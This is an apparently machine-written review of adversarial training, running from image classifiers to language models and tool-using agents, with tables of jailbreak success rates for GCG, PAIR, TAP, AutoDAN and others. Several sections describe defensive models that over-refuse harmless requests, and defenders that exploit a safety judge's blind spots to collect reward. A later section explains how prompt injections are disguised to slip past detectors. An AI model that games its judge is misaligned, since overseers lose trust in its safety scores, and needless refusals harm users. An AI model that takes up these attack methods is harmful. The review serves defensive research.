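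Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on which networks are compared. *VanillaBench* compares 184 robust networks with ordinary ones. About half of the comparisons use an ordinary network of a similar design because nobody had published a result for the exact design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trains the same networks with and without adversarial training on ImageNet, and finds a loss of about 10%.

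The Bartoldson network, at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking, has clean accuracy only 1.1 points below that of RobustBench's ordinary network, compared with 7.6 points for the 2017 PGD network. However, the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench* has 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.8 points above the Bartoldson network. More data and larger networks have clearly raised the clean accuracy of robust networks, but they may help ordinary ones as well.

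A developer can also combine a robust network with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists one such combination, MixedNUTS, at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The most robust single network has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, so the combination gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. But it has to run two networks for every image.

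Raising the weight β in the TRADES loss to gain robustness can lower both clean and robust accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy slightly, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

Besides reducing accuracy, training for robustness can make a network's probabilities less reliable. Croce and colleagues found that most robust CIFAR-10 networks in their collection were underconfident, assigning their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justified. The average mismatch was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Rescaling the probabilities after training removed much of the difference.

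### Certified training

AutoAttack searches for changes to an image that make a network fail, but finding none doesn't prove that the network is safe on that image. To make such a proof possible, certified training calculates the range of outputs that any allowed change could produce, and trains the network to keep the whole range on the correct side of the decision boundary.

For a linear classifier, it is easy to check whether any attack within the budget can change the answer. In the three-input example from the first section, if the budget is halved to 0.05, the score can fall by at most 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2, so no attack within that budget can change the answer.

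In a deeper network, the calculated ranges can be much wider than the true ones. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy it, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a method that tracks each unit's range separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, as if one copy could be 0.4 while the other is 0.6. These errors build up from layer to layer, so certified training favours weights that keep the calculated ranges narrow, which limits what the network can learn.

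RobustBench includes one certified network at 8/255, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, which may be partly because it has just five layers.

The Bartoldson network's 73.71% is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and a new attack could lower it. A certificate calculated after training would not establish the true figure. Croce and colleagues note that such proofs often greatly underestimate robustness, especially when certification was not part of the training.

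*LipShiFT* (2025) extends certified methods to a newer architecture, the vision transformer. Its model beat two earlier certified networks by 7.48 and 2.18 points under AutoAttack on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, but trailed the best certified network on every dataset. The tests used a budget of 36/255, so the results cannot be compared with RobustBench's figures at 8/255.

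## How are perturbations injected when the input is text?

An image is made of numbers, so an attacker can raise a colour value by 2/255 and still have an image. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only add, remove or replace whole tokens, and can't move "cat" a small fraction of the way towards "dog".

It is also unclear what counts as a small change to text. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while changing every word can preserve it, so researchers have no agreed measure on which to base a perturbation budget. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) drop the budget and let the attacker write anything. Their adversarial training therefore tries to restrict what the model will output, whereas adversarial training on images tries to keep the output steady when the input changes slightly.

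Finding an attack is also slow. An attacker who adds ten tokens to a request from a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible additions to choose from. A common attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tries several hundred of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights.

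Developers can avoid this search by perturbing the model's internal numbers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and each layer computes new lists, called hidden activations, from the previous ones. Embeddings and activations can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on an image.

| What the attack changes | Could a user send it? | Training method |
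|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Yes | R2D2 |
| Embeddings | Usually not | CAT and CAPO |
| Hidden activations | Usually not | Latent adversarial training |

Attacks on a model's internal representations take less computation than attacks on text, but most of them don't correspond to any text a user could type. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training on them protects a model against real prompts.

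### Attacking the text itself

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), the training method in *HarmBench*, saves time by never starting most of its attacks from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful reply it is meant to produce. The idea comes from free adversarial training, which carries image perturbations over from one batch to the next. One update works like this:

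1. Draw eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on these prompts and on a set of ordinary conversations.
4. Update the weights and keep the improved prompts in the pool.

Every 50 updates, the program resets a random fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied. The loss has three terms:

−log(1 − p(harmful reply | x′)) − log p(refusal | x′) − log p(y | x)

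Here x′ is an attack prompt, x is an ordinary request, and y is a good answer to x. The first term, the "away" loss, penalises the model for giving the harmful reply a high probability. This loss is 2.30 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.11 when it is 0.1. The second term, the "toward" loss, rewards a fixed refusal. The third is meant to keep the model useful.

At 20 minutes per attack, finding eight new attacks for each of the run's 500 updates would take about 1,333 GPU-hours. The actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

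Mazeika and colleagues started from Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a version of the same model fine-tuned without R2D2:

| Attack | How it works | Success on Zephyr | Success with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for tokens to add | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Reuses prompts written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
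| PAP | Rewrites the request to be persuasive | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the request repeatedly | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Another model explores a tree of rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Protection was strongest against the attack used in training and weakest against attacks that rewrite the request in fluent language.

R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for another fine-tuned Mistral model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the training preserved general performance. But Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a problem that this score didn't reflect. They gave the R2D2 model 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful ones in its training data. It answered only 42.5% of them, while Zephyr answered all 40. R2D2 had partly learned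 to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands, so it would refuse "Tell me a story" but answer the same request phrased as a polite question.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues kept the three-part structure of the R2D2 loss but replaced GCG with an attack on the embeddings. In their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), the attacker may move each token's embedding by up to ε. For Zephyr, ε was 7.5% of the average embedding length.

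If embeddings had only two numbers and an average length of 1, the attacker could move a token's embedding from (0.60, −0.80) to (0.66, −0.755), a distance of 0.075. If the nearest other token is much further away, the new point doesn't correspond to any token, but the model can still process it.

The attack takes ten steps, each of which makes a chosen harmful reply more likely:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ log p(harmful reply | x + δ)) )

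This differs from the usual attack on an image classifier, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. A language model can refuse in many ways, so making one refusal less likely might only produce a different one.

CAT's away loss is log p(harmful reply | x + δ), which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term could dominate training until the model stopped answering harmless requests, so they added a cut-off. They also tried R2D2's version of the term, which levels off at zero, but it gave a much worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

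A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model being trained with the original model:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

h measures how much training has shifted the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply. It is the change in the refusal's log-probability minus the change in the harmful reply's, where each change is from the original model without the attack to the trained model under attack. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's should grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The loss rises again when h exceeds the target, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

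Xhonneux and colleagues tested both methods on 40 harmful requests from *HarmBench*:

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| with CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
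| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |

Training on perturbations that no user could send protected the models against text attacks, most reliably against GCG. This protection depended on the perturbations. When the team trained Gemma on the CAPO loss without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 62.5 points when they used a single attack step with the full budget, much like FGSM. They tested the single-step version only against GCG, so it is unclear whether it would hold up as well against other attacks.

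They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could replace GCG for measuring robustness. That would make it easy to test every checkpoint. But all the models compared were versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that the correlation is based on only four data points.

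By their count, one R2D2 attack takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, one embedding attack takes 20, and R2D2's whole run takes 299 times as many passes as CAPO's. That ratio assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2. With the 500 that Mazeika and colleagues describe, it would be about 75.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Split the model into f, the layers that turn a prompt into hidden activations, and g, the layers that turn those activations into a reply. The attacker adds δ between the two. With a harmful reply ỹ and a refusal y, the two sides solve

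attacker: min over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

developer: min over θ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this version targeted because the attacker aims for a particular harmful reply. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which the attacker only tries to push the model away from the desired reply. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

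Researchers attack hidden activations because deeper layers seem to encode more abstract features, so a perturbation there might trigger a harmful behaviour that many different prompts could also trigger. Training against such perturbations might then remove the behaviour itself, and not just the model's response to certain wordings.

Sheshadri and colleagues used PGD on four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30), each with its own limit on the size of the perturbation. They perturbed only the activations for the prompt, because the attack and the model's training have different target replies. To keep the model useful, a developer can alternate the adversarial updates with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations, or add a KL penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on those conversations. The KL penalty generally worked better.

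On Llama-3 8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that included both embedding and latent attacks:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (starts the model's reply for it) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot (long prompts of bad examples) with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

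Refusal training alone accounted for most of the fall in GCG's success. In the Gemma experiment, however, training without attacks barely helped, so how much the perturbations add depends on the model and the loss. The perturbations mattered most against PAIR, which succeeded slightly more often after refusal training alone. The table doesn't show the separate effects of the latent and embedding attacks. The success rates may be too high, because the team's manual checks suggested that, in some cases, most of the replies its automatic judge classified as harmful were not.

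The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The new model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests, but that set may have been too easy. *MixAT* (2025) used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests chosen to detect models that refuse too much, to test a released Llama-3 model trained with latent attacks. That model answered 63.6% of the requests, compared with 98.0% for the original.

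On Llama-2, the combined method used more than 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Counting passes overstates the compute time saved because a GPU can run many of GCG's candidates at the same time.

### Combining text and embedding attacks

The MixAT method starts from the observation that text attacks and embedding attacks protect against different things. For each batch, it does the following:

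1. With a probability of 50%, replace the harmful requests with persuasive rewrites, made with PAP.
2. Run the embedding attack from CAT on whichever version it has.
3. Update the weights with the same away, toward and usefulness losses.

MixAT applies the embedding attack to jailbreak rewrites of a request as well as to the plain request. On Zephyr, GCG succeeded 55% of the time after training on the rewrites alone, and PAIR succeeded 55% of the time after training on embedding attacks alone. MixAT lowered the GCG rate to 12.5% and the PAIR rate to 0%. Alternating between the two kinds of attack, without combining them on the same prompt, gave 10% for GCG and 15% for PAIR.

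*MixAT* also tested whether the training attacks need to be made against the model's current weights. When they were all made in advance against the original weights, the share of requests for which at least one test attack worked rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3.

### The methods under the same attacks

Comparing success rates from different papers is unreliable. For PAIR attacks on the R2D2 model, Mazeika and colleagues report 48%, Xhonneux and colleagues report 60%, and *MixAT* reports 7.5%. The papers use different requests or attack set-ups. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2's behaviour depends heavily on whether its prompt uses the standard chat format.

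*MixAT* ran seven kinds of attack on each model, including plain harmful requests. "Any attack" below is the share of the 40 harmful requests for which at least one of the seven worked:

| Training on Zephyr 7B | GCG | PAIR | PAP | Any attack | XSTest requests answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
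| CAT | 12.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Latent, KL penalty | 45.0% | 85.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| Latent, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 stops GCG completely, yet at least one attack works on more than three quarters of the requests. A developer who tested R2D2 only with GCG, the attack used in training, would badly overestimate its robustness. A later section covers attacks designed to defeat such defences.

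The latent results on Zephyr probably understate how well the method works. No trained model was available, so *MixAT* trained its own with the official code and reports that it was hard to tune. One version's MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give. On Llama-3, the released latent model did much better than the one *MixAT* trained, with an attack success rate of 40% rather than 67.5% when success by any of the attacks counts.

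With 40 requests, the margin of error on MixAT's 15% is about 11 percentage points. MixAT's lead over R2D2 and CAT is far larger than that margin, but the difference between 15% and 7.5% is only three requests.

MixAT's lead in robustness carries over to other models, but its advantage on harmless requests mostly does not:

| Model | Training | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
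| Llama-3 8B | None | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | Latent (released model) | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 100% | 99.2% |
| | CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| | Latent, KL penalty | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 100% | 98.8% |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% |

On all three, the MixAT model refused more than half of the harmless requests. *MixAT* claims the best balance between robustness and usefulness, but a developer who wants to avoid unnecessary refusals might prefer the released latent model on Llama-3.

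All of these models date from 2023 or 2024. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of jailbreaks on AI agents, point out that newer models refuse more harmful requests even without an added defence, so a defence should be credited only with its improvement over the undefended model. They also warn that refusing plain requests is weak evidence that a model resists attacks. For example, before any adversarial training, plain harmful requests worked on Qwen2.5 32B 10% of the time, while PAIR worked 97.5%.

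### What model size and computation add

The largest image classifiers are among the most robust, but Mazeika and colleagues found no such pattern within six families of language models, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion weights. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range, from 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They mainly studied classification tasks, such as detecting spam, because even tiny models can do these well and wrong labels are easy to count.

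Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference.

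Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples with GCG, added them to a pool, trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data, and saved a checkpoint. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean data usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more.

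Some of this robustness carried over to other attacks. Models trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds up its added text token by token. When the attacker put the added tokens near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model resisted reliably. Training on random tokens helped little. It lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to just below 75%, and larger models gained even less.

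To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the developer has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model lie roughly on a line:

attack computation ≈ C × (training computation)ˢ

For every model size, the slope s was below 1. If s were 0.5, a developer who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. At a fixed model size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides double their spending.

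After the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. If that continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it, but this extrapolates from classifiers of up to about 12 billion weights. In Howe and colleagues' one test of generated replies, larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust than smaller ones, but all had already had safety training and the test did not include further adversarial training. Howe and colleagues also relied on GCG for their adversarial training, and they note that training with attacks on embeddings or hidden activations, which take less compute, might shift the balance towards the defender.

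## What changes when the attacker learns alongside the model?

R2D2 and CAT make new attacks as the model's weights change, but they always search the same way. A person or a second language model playing the attacker can also learn which tricks work.

### Training in rounds

In the simplest version, attackers look for failures in one checkpoint, the developer trains the model on what they find, and the attackers start again on the next checkpoint.

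Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used people as attackers in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Its classifier had to reject story continuations in which somebody got hurt. Contractors wrote examples that the classifier missed, and the team added them to the training data. The team measured progress by how long a contractor needed to find a new failure. Adversarial training roughly doubled this time, from 20 to 44 minutes for contractors working unaided and from 13 to 26 minutes for those with a software tool. One person could still find a failure in under an hour. All four classifiers that the team compared also rejected some harmless sentences, including one in which a boy says that his cut didn't hurt.

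*MART* (2023) replaced the contractors with a language model that writes new attacks in each round. The rate of unsafe replies fell by 84.7% when an automatic judge scored them, but by only 53.7% when people did.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, ran three rounds on Llama-3 8B, starting from a version without safety training. In each round the attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 seed prompts, and the target model answered each attack five times. A classifier labelled the 125,000 replies. The target then trained on pairs of replies to the same attack, one safe and one unsafe, to make the safe one more likely. The attacker trained on pairs of its own prompts, one that had worked and one that had failed. Afterwards, the team tested every attacker against every target:

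| Attacker | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

After three rounds, the newest attacker succeeded against the final target 74.0% of the time, more often than the original attacker had against the original target (54.9%). The original attacker's success rate fell to 3.1% against the final target, so a developer who kept testing only with that attacker would miss the target's vulnerability to newer attacks.

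Training in rounds still helped. Diao and colleagues also trained the original target once on the combined data from all three rounds. On their own test prompts, attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time against that model and 7.0% against the one trained in rounds, which also scored higher on MT-Bench (7.4 compared with 6.3).

### What each side receives and what earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used it to train attacker and defender at the same time. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats four steps:

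1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
2. The defender receives only the rewritten request and replies to it.
3. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
4. Both sides receive rewards based on these verdicts, and training updates the weights.

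Each side can reason before it writes, but the other side never receives that reasoning.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use similar rewards, worth one point for harmfulness and half a point for refusal:

| Request | Reply | Harmfulness | Refusal | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, no refusal | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
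| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The attacker receives the same amount with the opposite sign, plus or minus half a point for following the required format.

MAGIC makes half of the requests harmless to stop the defender from refusing everything. If all the requests were harmful, constant refusal would earn the maximum of 1.5 points each time. The harmless half lowers that average to 1.0.

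An attacker can also improve its score by dropping the harmful meaning of a request when rewriting it. MAGIC's refusal term depends on the original request, so the attacker loses 0.5 points if the defender gives a normal, safe answer to such a rewrite, compared with 1.5 if the defender refuses. MAGIC's attacker is instructed to stay on topic but gets no reward for doing so. Self-RedTeam bases the refusal term on the rewritten request and gives the attacker a bonus for keeping the original intent.

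Liu and colleagues support their method with a proof about Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. They assume that refusing always earns the defender zero. At equilibrium, the defender's average reward must then be at least zero for every prompt, because the attacker would otherwise switch to a prompt that earned the defender less. Wen and colleagues object that an average can hide harmful replies. For example, a defender that earned 1 point nine times and −1 once would average 0.8. Their own version rules this out by requiring the best possible reply to every prompt. Both teams acknowledge that real training only approximates an equilibrium, and both proofs count a reply as safe if the judge scores it as safe.

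The two methods also update the weights differently. Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender and rescales the rewards separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing goals still produce conflicting updates to the shared weights. MAGIC therefore uses two models and freezes one while the other trains, switching every 15 steps. Because an ordinary safety-trained model often refused to write attacks, Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned MAGIC's attacker on examples of 20 rewriting styles.

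### Does co-training beat a fixed set of attacks?

Wen and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5 7B with attacks that MAGIC had not used in training. GPT-4o, which had no part in MAGIC's training, judged the replies:

| Attack on HarmBench requests | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
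| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (collects and reuses strategies) | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Both methods helped against every attack, but AutoDAN-Turbo still worked more than half the time. The attacks also had small budgets, with PAIR limited to three iterations, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better. In a test with multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten strategies worked for 85.4% of harmful requests against MAGIC, compared with 94.9% against the original model.

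These figures don't show whether the attacker has to learn. For that, Wen and colleagues compared MAGIC with a defender trained against a frozen attacker and with one trained on plain requests without any attacker:

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
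| Plain requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. Training against the learning attacker produced the most useful defender, but attacks on that defender succeeded about seven percentage points more often than attacks on the other two. With 2,000 harmful prompts, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In this experiment, co-training mainly reduced unnecessary refusals and kept the answers good.

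MAGIC reduced usefulness more in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The share of XSTest requests the model answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. Its MMLU score barely changed.

Liu and colleagues report a clearer advantage for co-training. Across 14 safety benchmarks, models trained with their method, Self-RedTeam, were substantially more robust than models trained on fixed attack data. The largest reduction in attack success they report is 95%. Wen and colleagues found a smaller reduction when they tested the released 7B model on disguised harmful requests, where Self-RedTeam had lowered the success rate from 70.1% to 44.2%.

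### Prompt injection and the use of past attackers

Two projects from September 2026 apply the same idea to agents that use tools. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only write text at certain places in the tools' output. It receives the defending agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts, so if one injection fails, it can change the next one during the same task. Software, not a language model judge, checks the record of actions or the final state to determine whether the attack worked and whether the agent completed the user's task.

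The defender earns 1 point for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it and −1 for carrying out the attacker's goal. An agent that did nothing would average −0.2. Before training, the agent completed 39.6% of tasks safely and fell for the attack in 41.3%, which averages about −0.06, so even an agent this easily fooled scores higher by attempting tasks than by doing nothing.

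A defender trained only against the latest attacker may forget how to resist earlier ones. CoER keeps a pool of past attackers and another of past defenders, and mixes them with the current opponents. The past defenders make the attacker cope with different behaviour, which should keep it from relying on a weakness of the latest one. The experiments used Qwen3.5 9B:

| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
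|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training, current opponents only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training with past opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Full CoER | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training the model and attacker together, with pools of past opponents, lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by about five points compared with training on fixed attacks. The pools accounted for about two of those points. The team repeated the evaluation three times but did not repeat the training, so a second training run might give a different gap.

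Most of the improvement came from the last stage, in which the stored attackers targeted two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the defender learned to imitate runs where those models completed the task safely. In a separate comparison, imitation alone lowered adaptive attack success to 15.0% when the stronger models had faced fixed attacks, and to 6.0% when they had faced co-trained attackers. Also starting from the co-trained defender lowered it to 0.3%. Imitating stronger models therefore helped more than co-training alone, but co-training made the imitation more effective.

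The stage that helped more differed between outside benchmarks. On AgentLAB, co-training lowered attack success from 37.4% to 15.8%, and imitation then lowered it to 14.1%. On the harder version of InjecAgent, co-training lowered it from 22.7% to 17.4%, and imitation then lowered it to 2.0%.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) worried that defenders trained on fixed injections learn to spot obvious commands. They rewrote 48 standard attacks so that the attacker's goal looked like part of the user's task. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, which checks an agent's actions from outside.

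CODEL's attacker is a search program, not a model in training. For each task it builds a tree of choices about when to inject, which method to use and what to write, with GLM-5.2 supplying the text. It gives each branch the score

(successes / attempts) × average delay + bonus for branches it has rarely tried

The delay is the fraction of the run during which the agent keeps working normally after reading the injection. Suppose one branch succeeds 80% of the time with a delay of 0.1, and another succeeds 40% of the time with a delay of 0.5. Without the bonus their scores are 0.08 and 0.20, so the program explores the second branch further. The tree keeps its counts from round to round, and branches that the updated defender resists gradually lose priority.

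Yang and colleagues report that CODEL lowered attack success from 36.4% to 4.2%. Under attack, the agent completed 83.1% of its tasks, compared with 60.2% for the best existing defence. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing attacks, because CODEL also differs from existing defences in its rewards and training data.

### Attackers that repeat themselves and judges that miss harm

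Once an attacker finds a trick that works, training does little to push it toward others. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its prompts converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, regardless of the request it started from. Training both sides together made the attacks 17.8% more diverse, as measured by how similar their meanings were.

Wen and colleagues found that an attacker without the initial fine-tuning concentrated on a few strategies even when it trained alongside a changing defender, while the fine-tuned attacker developed a broader mixture. They also warn that diverse attacks aren't necessarily effective.

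A co-trained attacker can also be a poor test of the defender it trained with. MAGIC's attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against MAGIC's defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. The defender had adapted so well to the trained attacker that the attacker's extra skill no longer gave it an advantage.

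Training can also teach both the attacker and the defender to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses some kinds of harmful reply, the defender can get the full reward while still giving them. Results from the MAGIC experiments are consistent with this problem. On plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard classified 25.0% of the original model's replies as harmful, and GPT-4o classified 25.6% as harmful. After training with Qwen3Guard as the judge, the rate fell to 1.9% as measured by Qwen3Guard, but only to 13.4% as measured by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's finer scale makes it a more rigorous judge. That may be true, but it doesn't easily explain why the two rates were so close before training.

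Liang, Ma and colleagues, in *ARES*, look for failures in the reward model, the model that supplies the training scores, as well as in the language model. A third model, the "Safety Mentor", writes an attack together with a safe reply and a harmful one. The team checks whether the reward model gives the harmful example a high score, and whether the language model itself answers harmfully. Each kind of failure calls for a different repair:

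| What fails | What the team retrains |
|---|---|
| The reward model favours a harmful reply, but the language model doesn't produce one | Reward model |
| The language model answers harmfully, and the reward model gives it a low score | Language model |
| The language model answers harmfully, and the reward model gives it a high score | Both |

The team repairs the reward model before the language model, because the language model learns from the reward model's scores. Both repairs include ordinary helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent unnecessary refusals. ARES makes successful topics and tactics more likely, but caps how much weight any one of them can gain so that the Safety Mentor doesn't repeat itself.

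ARES still relies on a separate language model to judge which of the tested model's replies are harmful. If that judge and the reward model both miss a kind of harm, the repair will miss it too.

### Nine rounds of Go

Even with a perfect judge, attacker and defender might keep adapting to each other without the defender becoming robust in general. The board game Go is a good test of this because its rules decide who wins and limit the attacker to legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained attackers that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. The same attackers lost to human amateurs. Their main strategy was the cyclic attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones and does not detect that the attacker is about to capture it.

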